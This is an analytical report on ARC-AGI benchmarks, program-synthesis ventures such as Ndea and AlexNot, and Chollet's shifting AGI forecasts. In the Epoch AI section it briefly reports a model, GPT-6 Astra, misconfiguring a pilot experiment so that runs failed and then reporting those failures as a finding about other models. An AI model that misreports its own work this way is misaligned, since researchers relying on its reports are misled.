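ARC Prize has named four startups that took up related ideas: Basis, Tufa Labs, Agemo and Symbolica. Tufa Labs later won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk describes it as a Zurich laboratory that Benjamin Crouzier started to work on AGI and on reasoning like that of OpenAI's o-series models. It therefore started closer to the mainstream than Ndea did. But its agent The Duck, which won an interim prize in June, plays games by writing and running Python.

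Poetiq's refinement loop also relies on a language model to suggest programs, so its system can improve whenever somebody releases a better model. This reliance is a commercial weakness too, because the companies that make the models can build similar loops into them. Ndea, by contrast, would own something that other companies lack, but it has to build its own guide for the search.

### AlexNot

AlexNot, an independent project from 2026, uses program search without a neural network. Its name is a play on AlexNet. As Case and Danger describe it, AlexNot looks for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, which is also the principle behind symbolic descent. It uses an evolutionary search, which varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search, and people can read every step of the reasoning. AlexNot produces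 a range of possible answers with estimated probabilities instead of a single best answer.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public test set of ARC-AGI-2, solving 16 of the 120 tasks. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, so all 240 contest tasks would cost less than one cent. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% at about $0.20 per task. AlexNot was about 800 times cheaper per solved task, though the tasks it solved were probably among the easiest.

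Case and Danger say this score is on par with the top three private scores of 2025, which ranged from 12.64% to 24.03%. The comparison is too generous, because anyone can study the public tasks while designing a program. Wind's 2020 solver scored about half as high on private tasks as on public ones. AlexNot's pattern-matchers also contain a good deal of human knowledge, which counts as priors in Chollet's formula.

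AlexNot and NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, together scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's winning score was 24.03%, but that was on the private tasks and the leaderboard uses the semi-private ones, so the difference may overstate or understate AlexNot's contribution. The combination is still practical because AlexNot can attempt every task in under five minutes, which leaves almost all of the 12-hour limit for NVARC.

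Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that neural systems would benefit from more symbolic reasoning, and they sketch ways for language models to turn themselves into hybrids. They do not recommend returning to purely symbolic AI.

The table compares the approaches.

| System | What it searches over | What guides the search | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndea's symbolic descent | Short symbolic models | Deep learning | Described in talks |
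| NLI | Sequences of learned tokens | Gradient descent through a neural interpreter | 91–100% on three tests with short lists |
| Tufa Labs' The Duck | Python programs for playing a game | A small open language model | An interim prize in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest |
| Poetiq | Programs for each puzzle | A commercial language model and the results of running its code | 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at $31 per task |
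| AlexNot | Readable programs that compress the examples | Evolution and hand-written pattern-matchers | 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per task |

### Whether general models have overtaken the bet

Ndea claims on its website that deep learning "crumbles when faced with open-ended problems" and only reflects what was in its training data. This claim was easier to defend in January 2025 than in late 2026, by which time general models had written new mathematical proofs and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need. These models could also write a program, run it and use the result to improve the next version, so anyone with access to one already had a capable program-synthesis system.

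*Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models* (2026), a talk at a leading programming languages conference, says language models have "fundamentally remodeled the landscape" of program synthesis. In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2026) asks why an intelligent system needs explicit symbolic reasoning at all, given how well modern models do with little of it.

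Chollet distinguishes Ndea's work from code generation because Ndea aims to replace the way machines learn. In the March 2026 interview, he attributed the success of coding agents to automatic tests of whether a program works, and he did not think it necessarily reflected greater fluid intelligence. That is a fair explanation of progress in programming, but it explains less about progress on ARC-AGI-3, which he designed to measure fluid intelligence and whose hidden games differ from the public ones. Most of the high scores on the hidden games came after the interview.

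The case for Ndea's approach now rests on efficiency, exactness and readable models. Chaudhuri includes reliability and interpretability among the advantages of combining symbolic programs with neural networks, but a Python program has these advantages no matter how it was written. If a language model writes a program to calculate a tax, an accountant can inspect the rules, and the program will give the same answer every time. Ndea could still offer more if its learner were also readable, since nobody can currently inspect a language model well enough to know why it wrote one program instead of another.

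Efficiency is the better argument, because language models still need enormous amounts of training data. A system that learned from a few examples would be most valuable where data are scarce, as in much of science. Case and Danger report that a version of AlexNot rediscovered known equations in physics, biology and business from sparse and noisy measurements. But rediscovery is easier than discovery, because the designers already know which kinds of equation have worked. The evidence from the ARC puzzles is also mixed, since AlexNot is extremely cheap but solves few of them. NLI learned its own operations but needed millions of training tasks, and nobody has yet combined the strengths of AlexNot and NLI in a system that performs as well as the leading general models.

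Expert opinion gives Ndea only limited support. In a survey reported by Scientific American, the vast majority of respondents said neural networks alone would not be enough for human-level AI, and most thought AI would also need to rely heavily on symbolic methods. But a language model that writes and runs Python already uses symbolic methods, so the respondents could be right even if Ndea's approach is unnecessary.

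Ndea would have a convincing result if its system matched general models on new kinds of task after training on a thousandth as much data. By Chollet's own estimate, any one company is unlikely to achieve this. If ten ventures each had an independent 10% chance, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. But ventures that share an assumption tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower. These ventures add some chance of a sudden advance towards AGI, but their failure would be weak evidence that AGI will arrive late, because general models are improving without them.

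## Chollet's AGI forecasts from 2019 to 2026

Chollet puts Ndea's chance of success at 10–15%, but he expects AGI around 2030. He was much less optimistic two years earlier. The table lists his main statements about when AGI would arrive and how long the ARC benchmarks would last.

| Date | Subject | What he said | Implied date | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Sceptical that a language model would score 80% within a year | After June 2025 | Language models retrieve stored patterns |
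| October 2024 | AGI | Still a very long way off | None | Language models could not adapt to novelty |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 might score under 30% | None | Early test results |
| August 2025 | AGI | About five years away; a year earlier he would have said about ten | 2030, previously 2034 | Models had begun to adapt at test time |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Saturated in "about one year" | Early 2027 | Faster if laboratories targeted it |
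| March 2026 | AGI | 2030 or the early 2030s | 2030 to about 2033 | Around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7 |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Progress about twice as fast as he had anticipated | No new AGI date | GPT-6 Astra's results |

Chollet appears to use AGI in ARC Prize's sense of human-level learning efficiency. His wording doesn't make clear whether he thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2030 or considers that date just a plausible guess.

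### The 2017 essay and the 2019 paper

Chollet's earlier writing focused more on the speed of progress than on dates. In a 2017 essay, he argued against an intelligence explosion, the idea that a machine able to design better machines would start a cycle of ever faster improvement. He thought that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems, and that most of what people can do comes from their civilisation's tools and knowledge rather than individual brains. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better research tools. Yet he thought it had advanced at a roughly steady rate despite a huge increase in resources, because new bottlenecks keep appearing.

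The essay set no date for AGI, but if Chollet was right about bottlenecks, AI systems that do AI research would bring it only modestly sooner. In September 2026, his organisation, ARC Prize, was exploring how future benchmarks could evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation".

The 2019 paper that introduced ARC gave no date for AGI. Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle the puzzles. This judgement covered only the methods of 2019, so it gave forecasters little help in estimating how long better ones would take to develop.

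### From ten years to five

Chollet's ten-year forecast in August 2024 implied AGI in August 2034, and his five-year forecast in August 2025 implied August 2030. His expected date moved four years earlier. The remaining wait fell by five years because a year had also passed.

The four-year figure is imprecise because "about ten" and "about five" are round numbers. If "about ten" covers eight to twelve years, the first date lies between 2032 and 2036. If "about five" covers four to seven, the second lies between 2029 and 2032. The change could then be anywhere from zero to seven years. The ten-year figure is also Chollet's recollection of what he would have said. His October 2024 remark that AGI was a very long way off is consistent with ten years, but also with twenty or thirty.

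The size of the change also depends on what a forecaster with no new information would have said in August 2025. Someone who expected steady progress would have kept the date at 2034, which was then nine years away. Someone who thought AGI required an invention with the same chance of being discovered each year would still have said ten years, or 2035, because a year without the discovery doesn't bring it any closer. Compared with 2035, Chollet's forecast moved by five years.

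In this second model, a 50% chance of discovery within ten years corresponds to a 6.7% chance each year, and a 50% chance within five years corresponds to 12.9%. Chollet's change of mind therefore nearly doubled his implied yearly chance.

### Adaptation at test time

OpenAI's o3 produced the first result that clearly changed Chollet's view. In a December 2024 statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, he wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3".

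He was more cautious about what the result meant for AGI. In January 2025, he posted on Bluesky that ARC-AGI-1 was the most basic test of fluid intelligence he could design. Failing it showed that a system had almost no ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems, while passing it showed some ability but gave little indication of how much, or of how close the system was to a human.

Going from no ability to adapt to some ability could still justify moving a forecast by years. Suppose a forecaster expects researchers to take five years to find a method that lets machines adapt, and another five to develop it into AGI. If somebody finds the method tomorrow, the forecast drops from ten years to five, even if the first version is weak and expensive. Chollet did not explain his forecasts this way, but his numbers are consistent with this reasoning.

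In a 2025 talk reported by The Decoder, Chollet credited the progress that persuaded him to a shift in 2024 towards test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its own behaviour to suit the problem it is given. This broad category includes test-time training, program search and the long chains of thought of reasoning models. He argued that making models bigger had stopped advancing intelligence, and that GPT-4.5 remained far behind people on ARC. He likewise wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), the abstract of a talk at a machine-learning conference, that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

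The evidence for this came mainly from ARC-AGI-1. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the released version of o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-4.5 scored 0%. Chollet and his colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise, so the benchmark could not yet show that reasoning models adapted better than large non-reasoning models.

Pretraining and adaptation are also hard to separate. OpenAI built o3 from a pretrained language model, and most of the experiments described earlier found that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's existing solutions more reliable. If so, better pretraining would give a model more solutions to draw on when it adapts. Chollet can be right that pretraining alone was not enough even if further pretraining helps every system that adapts at test time.

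GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. With private reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 using the Standard harness, above the previous record, Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%. Something other than longer private reasoning had evidently improved. It could have been pretraining, reinforcement learning or better use of written notes, but OpenAI has not released enough information for outsiders to tell.

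### Why ARC-AGI-6 or 7

In March 2026, Chollet predicted that AGI would arrive in 2030 or the early 2030s, around when he expected ARC Prize to release its sixth or seventh benchmark. When o3's scores came out, he had written that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize similarly says its benchmarks are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Chollet's forecast therefore implied that the designers would find such a gap three or four more times.

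The dates are consistent with a new benchmark every year. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. At that rate, ARC-AGI-6 would come out in 2029 and ARC-AGI-7 in 2030. If each lasted about a year, as Chollet expected of ARC-AGI-3, models would saturate them in 2030 and 2031.

This is a weak basis for a date, because ARC Prize decides when to release a benchmark, and the first two came out more than five years apart. The designers might also run out of ideas for suitable tasks before the gap closes, especially for abilities that take people months to learn and are hard to test in an afternoon.

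Chollet's forecast date for AGI did not move closer between August 2025 and March 2026, and "the early 2030s" may be slightly later than his earlier answer. The date did not move closer even though the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose sharply in that period, reaching 84.6% in early 2026. A likely reason is that he discounted those scores. In a February 2026 post, he wrote that the big laboratories had directly targeted ARC-AGI-2. Under his definition, skill gained that way counts little toward intelligence.

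### Whether he halved his forecast in September 2026

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) retells another outlet's article in Portuguese. It reports that Chollet found progress to be twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier. It gives no new date, and a reader could easily conclude that he had halved his estimate of the time to AGI.

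In his post about ARC-AGI-3, which a commenter copied to Hacker News, Chollet recalled being asked when ARC Prize released the benchmark how long it would take a frontier model to saturate it. He had said about a year, depending on how directly developers worked towards it. Six months had passed, so he concluded that the progress Astra represented "happened about 2x faster than I anticipated".

The "2x" therefore compares a year with six months for one benchmark. Chollet added that the speed of progress would surprise many people, which suggests that his broader expectations may have risen too, but the post gives no AGI forecast. TechRadar's October 2026 quotation of the day, in which Afifi-Sabet repeats Chollet's 2024 remark about OpenAI, does not give one either. The 2030 estimate from March 2026 remains the best guide to his position.

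The factor of two is roughly right if Astra saturated the benchmark. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March and published Astra's results 162 days later, on 3 September. A year is 2.25 times as long as that. Counting from Chollet's February post instead gives a factor between 1.7 and 2.

Whether Astra had saturated the benchmark depends on the harness. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter but only 62.7% with the Standard harness. (The Next Web notes that Chollet gave the lower figure as 66% in a post, but ARC Prize's published table has 62.7%.) In February, he had described models as performing very poorly "with a minimal harness", which is closest to the Standard one. By November, the best Standard score was still only 81.2%. Judged by Standard scores, his forecast of about a year has not failed, and it runs until early 2027.

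Laboratories may have trained their models on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize cannot check whether they did. If so, the benchmark was beaten early for a reason Chollet had allowed for in his condition about targeting, and the result is weaker evidence of general progress. Another Hacker News commenter thought that anyone measuring the speed of progress should also account for the growth in computing power since the benchmark's release.

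Even if progress on ARC-AGI-3 was twice as fast as expected, the effect on the date of AGI could be small. In March 2026, mid-2030 was a little over four years away. If ARC-AGI-3 was the first of several stages and took six months instead of twelve, AGI would arrive six months sooner, at the end of 2029, provided the later stages stayed on schedule. The whole wait would halve, with AGI arriving in about spring 2028, only if every later stage also took half as long. Fast progress on one benchmark is little reason to assume that, and the bottlenecks in Chollet's 2017 essay are a reason to doubt it.

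### His record on the benchmarks

Nobody can score Chollet's AGI forecasts yet, but his benchmark forecasts give some idea of his judgement. In June 2024, he doubted that a language model would score 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year. Six months later, o3 passed that mark, though only in its expensive setting, and Chollet could argue that o3 was more than a language model.

In December 2024, Chollet suggested that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30%, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. He was right about the drop, at least for the released o3, which scored 3%. His human figure looks too high for ordinary people, who averaged between 60% and 75% depending on how ARC Prize counted. But he specified a smart person, and the best participants may well have scored over 95%.

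Chollet expected slower progress than actually occurred on ARC-AGI-1 and, if the Provider Adapter counts, on ARC-AGI-3. He was off by a factor of about two in both cases. His ARC-AGI-2 prediction was about one existing model, so it didn't test how well he predicts the pace of improvement in new models. Two errors in the same direction are a modest reason to think his AGI forecast of 2030 may be too late.

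They are not a good reason to halve his AGI forecast. A benchmark gives developers a clear target and a score they can use to guide training. AGI, as ARC Prize defines it, includes skills that nobody has built a test or gathered data for, so companies can't focus on it in the same way. Progress on those skills could be much slower than on a popular benchmark.

### Consistency with his theory

Chollet's updates fit claim A, that general intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills. He barely changed his forecast while language models improved on tests of knowledge, and moved it earlier when a model began to solve unfamiliar puzzles. He did this without loosening his criteria for AGI. After Astra's results, his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

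Some critics make the opposite complaint, that ARC Prize keeps raising the bar by replacing each benchmark once a model masters it. Accusing ARC Prize of bad faith is unfair, because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove a system was AGI. But the complaint identifies a practical problem with the forecast. If a model masters ARC-AGI-7 in 2031 and the designers then produce an eighth benchmark, Chollet's date will have passed without AGI by his own test. If they stop because they can't find suitable tasks, somebody will have to judge whether the gap has closed or the designers have run out of ideas.

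Chollet's updates to his forecasts are consistent with claim B, that general intelligence requires program search joined to deep learning, if "program search" is read as broadly as he reads it. He believed that o3 was searching for programs, so the necessary combination had arrived sooner than he expected. On this reading, claim B was a reason to expect AGI to arrive late only until December 2024.

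Chollet's updates are much harder to justify on the strict reading of claim B, which requires a systematic search that learns its own building blocks. No such system had come close to the leading models by August 2025, when he cut his forecast to five years, or by March 2026, when he confirmed it. Someone who accepts his criticisms of language models and the strict version of claim B could reasonably reject his date. The main ideas behind deep learning existed for decades before the field took off in about 2012, and program synthesis could take as long.

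Chollet's updates also give some support to people who expected language models to lead towards AGI. In June 2024, he thought OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. Little more than a year later, he had brought his own forecast forward by four years, and the result that most changed his view came from an OpenAI system built on a language model. Both judgements can be true, since language models could delay progress towards AGI and still contribute to it, but he could no longer treat them as irrelevant.

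The evidence only partly supports Chollet's critics. One Hacker News commenter rejected the idea that the ARC benchmarks needed new methods, saying that ten times the parameters and ten times the test-time compute usually solved them. Early results mainly support the part about test-time compute, since scaling up models had barely raised ARC-AGI-1 scores by early 2024 and the large gains came after developers found ways to make that compute useful. Marcus, who shares some of Chollet's doubts about pure deep learning, also expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

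Chollet's low odds for Ndea suggest how far his expectations have moved. Suppose that by "2030 or the early 2030s" he means a 50% chance of AGI by then. Even if Ndea's entire 10–15% chance fell within that period, it would account for at most 30% of that probability. Most of the rest would have to come from other developers, and the leading ones are building on language models.

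## What ARC results can and cannot say about when AGI arrives

Chollet's forecast of about 2030 depends partly on benchmarks that ARC Prize hasn't built yet. Estimating a date from existing scores requires assuming that a system that passes the tests is close to AGI, that scores will keep improving at their past pace, and that systems with high ARC scores also tend to do well at other work.

### Passing and failing

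ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, so a system is not AGI if it can't learn some skill that people learn easily. Passing a test removes one counterexample but doesn't show how many others exist.

Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 10% chance of being AGI. She thinks a real AGI would pass a certain benchmark 99% of the time, and a lesser model half the time. A failure would lower her estimate to 0.2%, but a pass would raise it only to 18%. If lesser models passed only 5% of the time, a pass would raise her estimate to 69%. ARC-AGI-1 looked like such a benchmark for five years, but models have since passed all three ARC-AGI benchmarks, and ARC Prize has called none of those models AGI.

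A failure on ARC is evidence of a gap in a model's abilities only if the model itself caused the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so part of the apparent gap came from the software around the model. Even a real gap can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because such gaps can close within months. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September.

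### How long each benchmark lasted

The table shows the number of months from each benchmark's release until a system first reached 80% and 85%. It excludes results from the contests, which limit hardware. ARC Prize set 85% as the target for its grand prizes on the first two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Released | Reached 80% | Reached 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 (61 months) | December 2024 (61 months) |
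| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | By February 2026 (11 months) | By June 2026 (15 months) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | March 2026 | September 2026 (5 months) | September 2026 (5 months) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | November 2026 (under 8 months) | Not by early December 2026 |

Two entries are very close calls. In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues listed Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, about half a task short of 85%, so that benchmark lasted less than a year only if the threshold is set slightly below 85%. On the Standard harness, Faisal reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports 79%, which would fall short of even the 80% mark.

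The benchmarks took longer to beat under contest limits. No team reached 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in the 2024 contest, five years after the benchmark's release. ARC-AGI-2 went unbeaten for 20 months, and the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 still scores below 75%.

### Why the lifetimes don't give a date

In the most dramatic version of the trend, the benchmarks lasted 61 months, then 11, then 5, each on average about 30% as long as the one before. At that rate, a fourth would last seven weeks, a fifth two weeks and a sixth four days. Three data points are too few to distinguish this continued decline from a levelling off at a few months, which could happen because companies release new models every few months and a benchmark can't be beaten between releases.

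A benchmark's lifetime also depends on when its designers publish it. If ARC Prize had released all three benchmarks in November 2019, and the same models had beaten them on the same dates, the benchmarks would have lasted 61, 75 and 82 months, each longer than the one before.

Effort on ARC also grew. The 2020 contest offered $20,000, the 2024 contest $1 million, and the two 2026 contests over $2 million. ARC Prize reports that OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began citing ARC results in their model documentation during 2025. More effort can shorten a benchmark's lifetime even if nobody gets better at building general intelligence. If beating a benchmark takes 100 units of work, a field that does 20 units a year needs five years, and a field that does 200 needs six months.

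Scores on a single benchmark can also jump when broader ability has risen only modestly. GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the two models scored 166 and 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude Fable 5.1 between them at 164. One possible reason is that a game requires many correct inferences in a row. If a game requires ten, raising a player's accuracy on each inference from 75% to 95% would raise the share of games completed from 6% to 60%.

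Test conditions changed too. The choice of harness alone moved Astra's best score by 37 points. Budgets may also have changed. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mike Knoop, gives a limit of $10,000 per official run, but the twelve Astra runs ARC Prize published in September each cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

### Falling costs

Vahdati and colleagues report a 390-fold fall in the cost of ARC-AGI-1, but they compare two quite different ways of using a model. The December 2024 preview of o3 made 1,024 attempts at each task and scored 87.5%. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per task. The size of the fall depends on which other model's price is used to estimate the preview's cost, and on which of the preview's two runs is the starting point.

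| o3 preview run | Borrowed price | Cost per task | Score | Fall to GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 samples | o1 | $3,400 | 87.5% | 290-fold |
| 1,024 samples | o3-pro | $4,560 | 87.5% | 390-fold |
| 1,024 samples | o1-pro | $34,000 | 87.5% | 2,900-fold |
| 6 samples | o3-pro | $27 | 75.7% | 2.3-fold |

The last row understates progress, because GPT-5.2 Pro also scored about 15 points higher. The estimates range from 2.3-fold to 2,900-fold, which is too wide to support a forecast. Knoop said in March that an AGI costing $50 million to do an hour of human work would have no economic use. If such a system existed, its price would fall to $50 an hour in a little over two years at a 390-fold annual decline, and in more than sixteen years at a 2.3-fold decline.

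Costs across the three benchmarks don't show a trend either. Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $7.17 per task on ARC-AGI-1 and $13.62 on ARC-AGI-2. Astra cost about $342 per game on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, but a game has several levels and can take hundreds of moves. These systems cost about 1.4 times what ARC Prize paid people on the first benchmark, 0.8 times on the second and at least 19 times on the third.

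The human side of the ratio is just as uncertain. ARC Prize calculates that if it counted only the energy a tester's brain uses, priced as electricity, a game would cost 0.067 cents, which would make Astra about 500,000 times as expensive. That comparison overstates Astra's relative cost, since its price also covers chips, staff and profit.

Cost trends can help estimate how soon people will be able to afford an ability that some machine already has, but they can't show when a machine will gain an ability that none has yet.

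### The charge of moved goalposts

Critics accuse Chollet and ARC Prize of playing down the significance of each benchmark once a model beats it. The charge has some basis in what they said about the first one. In 2019, Chollet argued that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence" and allow fair comparisons of general intelligence between people and machines. When ARC Prize launched in June 2024, Knoop wrote that a solution would at least create a new programming paradigm, in which programs generalize perfectly and reliably. He also believed that a solution was on the critical path to AGI.

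Six months later o3 passed the target score, and in January 2025 Chollet described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic test of fluid intelligence he could design. In March, ARC Prize said the benchmark had identified the moment in late 2024 when AI moved beyond pure memorization. That is still a large claim, but a much weaker one than a claim of perfect and reliable generalization.

Knoop's "critical path" remark holds up, since a step on the way to AGI needn't be the last one. His minimum claim does not hold up unless "solution" meant something stricter than a high score, because o3 still failed 34 public tasks that ARC Prize considered straightforward for people. The 2019 claim about fair comparisons has also held up poorly. People averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks and o3 scored 91.5%, yet Chollet did not conclude that o3 had more general intelligence than the average person. His reasons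 were good, including o3's practice on similar tasks and its enormous use of computation, but they imply that the raw scores were not a fair comparison.

The charge of moving the goalposts fails for the definition of AGI itself. Chollet has used learning efficiency as his standard since 2019, and he announced a second benchmark in 2022, more than two years before o3. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best models scored under 1%, and ARC Prize warned then that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize replies more generally in *GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its benchmarks have to advance as AI does. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target".

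ARC Prize's founders overestimated what beating ARC-AGI-1 would bring, so it is reasonable to discount what they say a future pass would mean. In December 2024, a forecaster who took their statements from that year literally would have moved the predicted arrival of AGI much too close.

### Brockman's claim and ARC Prize's answer

When OpenAI presented Astra on 3 September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra* cited the 99.9% ARC result and quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model had in effect reached human parity on the benchmark. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and added, "I think it might be about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

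In its post on the results, which doesn't mention Brockman, ARC Prize called Astra a step change in capability but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI" because the games are narrow in scope. This is consistent with Kamradt's remark, since parity on one benchmark can coexist with large gaps elsewhere.

Brockman's statement is hard to test because he gave no criterion. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. By that standard, he judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but still well behind people in some important areas. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and how efficiently the model learned. A forecaster could therefore accept Mollick's verdict and still expect AGI in ARC Prize's sense to be years away.

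### Tests of open-ended innovation

ARC Prize had begun work on a fourth benchmark by March 2026 and planned a fifth. TBPN Digest reports that ARC Prize intended to release one a year for two years if progress justified it, but did not commit to a timetable. It also reports that Knoop would accept that AGI had arrived once ARC Prize ran out of gaps to test.

After Astra, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI). Before AI systems proved hundreds of open results in mathematics in 2026, it had written on its benchmarks page that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". A version of this claim is still defensible, because people had posed many of those problems, and choosing a worthwhile problem is a different skill from finding a proof, which has a definite standard of correctness.

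A test of innovation would have to depart from the design that made ARC results easy to interpret. Ordinary people can find the one right answer to an ARC puzzle in minutes, but there is no answer key for an innovation, and most people never make a scientific discovery, let alone in a 90-minute session. If only a few experts could pass, a model's failure would no longer show that it lacks an ability nearly everyone has. The designers could ask for small inventions instead, such as a new game that strangers enjoy, but human judges would have to score them, and the judges' tastes would affect the result.

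### Real work at Epoch AI

ARC scores do not seem to track general ability closely, since models that have nearly finished the benchmarks can still fall short at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, met 65% of the standard on average, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

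An earlier round shows what these percentages mean. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each piece of work against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. Handing a task over to a model would be safe only if its work scored 100%. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. Models did better on clearly defined jobs, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when it was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked to design a graphic to match.

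One of Astra's mistakes is especially relevant to ARC-AGI-3. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra was excellent at working out why something had happened in the ARC games, but there a wrong theory soon leads to a move that doesn't work. Nothing in the pilot experiment forced Astra to check whether its own settings had caused the failures.

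In March, Knoop expected ARC-AGI-3 to show in advance when agents would be able to work effectively in open-ended, unfamiliar domains. The perfect score came in September, but in October and November Epoch still found the models weakest on open-ended work. The score therefore did not mean that the models were ready for such work, though two months is a short time and his prediction may yet come true.

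There is a similar gap between ARC scores and performance on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on a paid freelance project is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8. The same models scored 89.2% and 72.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Both benchmarks rank Fable 5 higher, but an employer could not have predicted the freelance rates from the ARC scores.

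None of this shows that AGI is far off. The best rate on the freelance index has risen from 2.5% at launch, though stronger software around the models accounts for part of the rise. Epoch has dropped one charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Performance can also improve suddenly on work that must meet many requirements at once. If a model meets each of 20 independent requirements 82% of the time, about 2% of its work meets them all. If it meets each one 99% of the time, about four-fifths of its work does. Epoch's tests measure finished work rather than learning efficiency, so a model could pass them all and still need far more training data than a person.

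### Forecasts made in autumn 2026

Several forecasters revised their views that autumn, mostly towards earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. In November, they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

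Lifland and colleagues' biggest single reason was a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated measures such as the quality of models' research judgement, staff reports of higher productivity and the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated. None of these calculations uses an ARC score.

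*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares earlier forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Todd also cites coding tests, the length of tasks that models can complete, and company revenue. ARC is therefore one of many benchmarks on which models improved sooner than forecast, and Chollet's underestimates were typical of the period. Forecasters who have already moved their AGI date earlier because of results in mathematics and coding shouldn't count the early ARC results as fully independent evidence.

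Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that on 1 September the best models could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He attributes the gap to benchmark designers favouring tasks that a computer can grade. He acknowledges that his critique uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration persuaded Lifland and colleagues.

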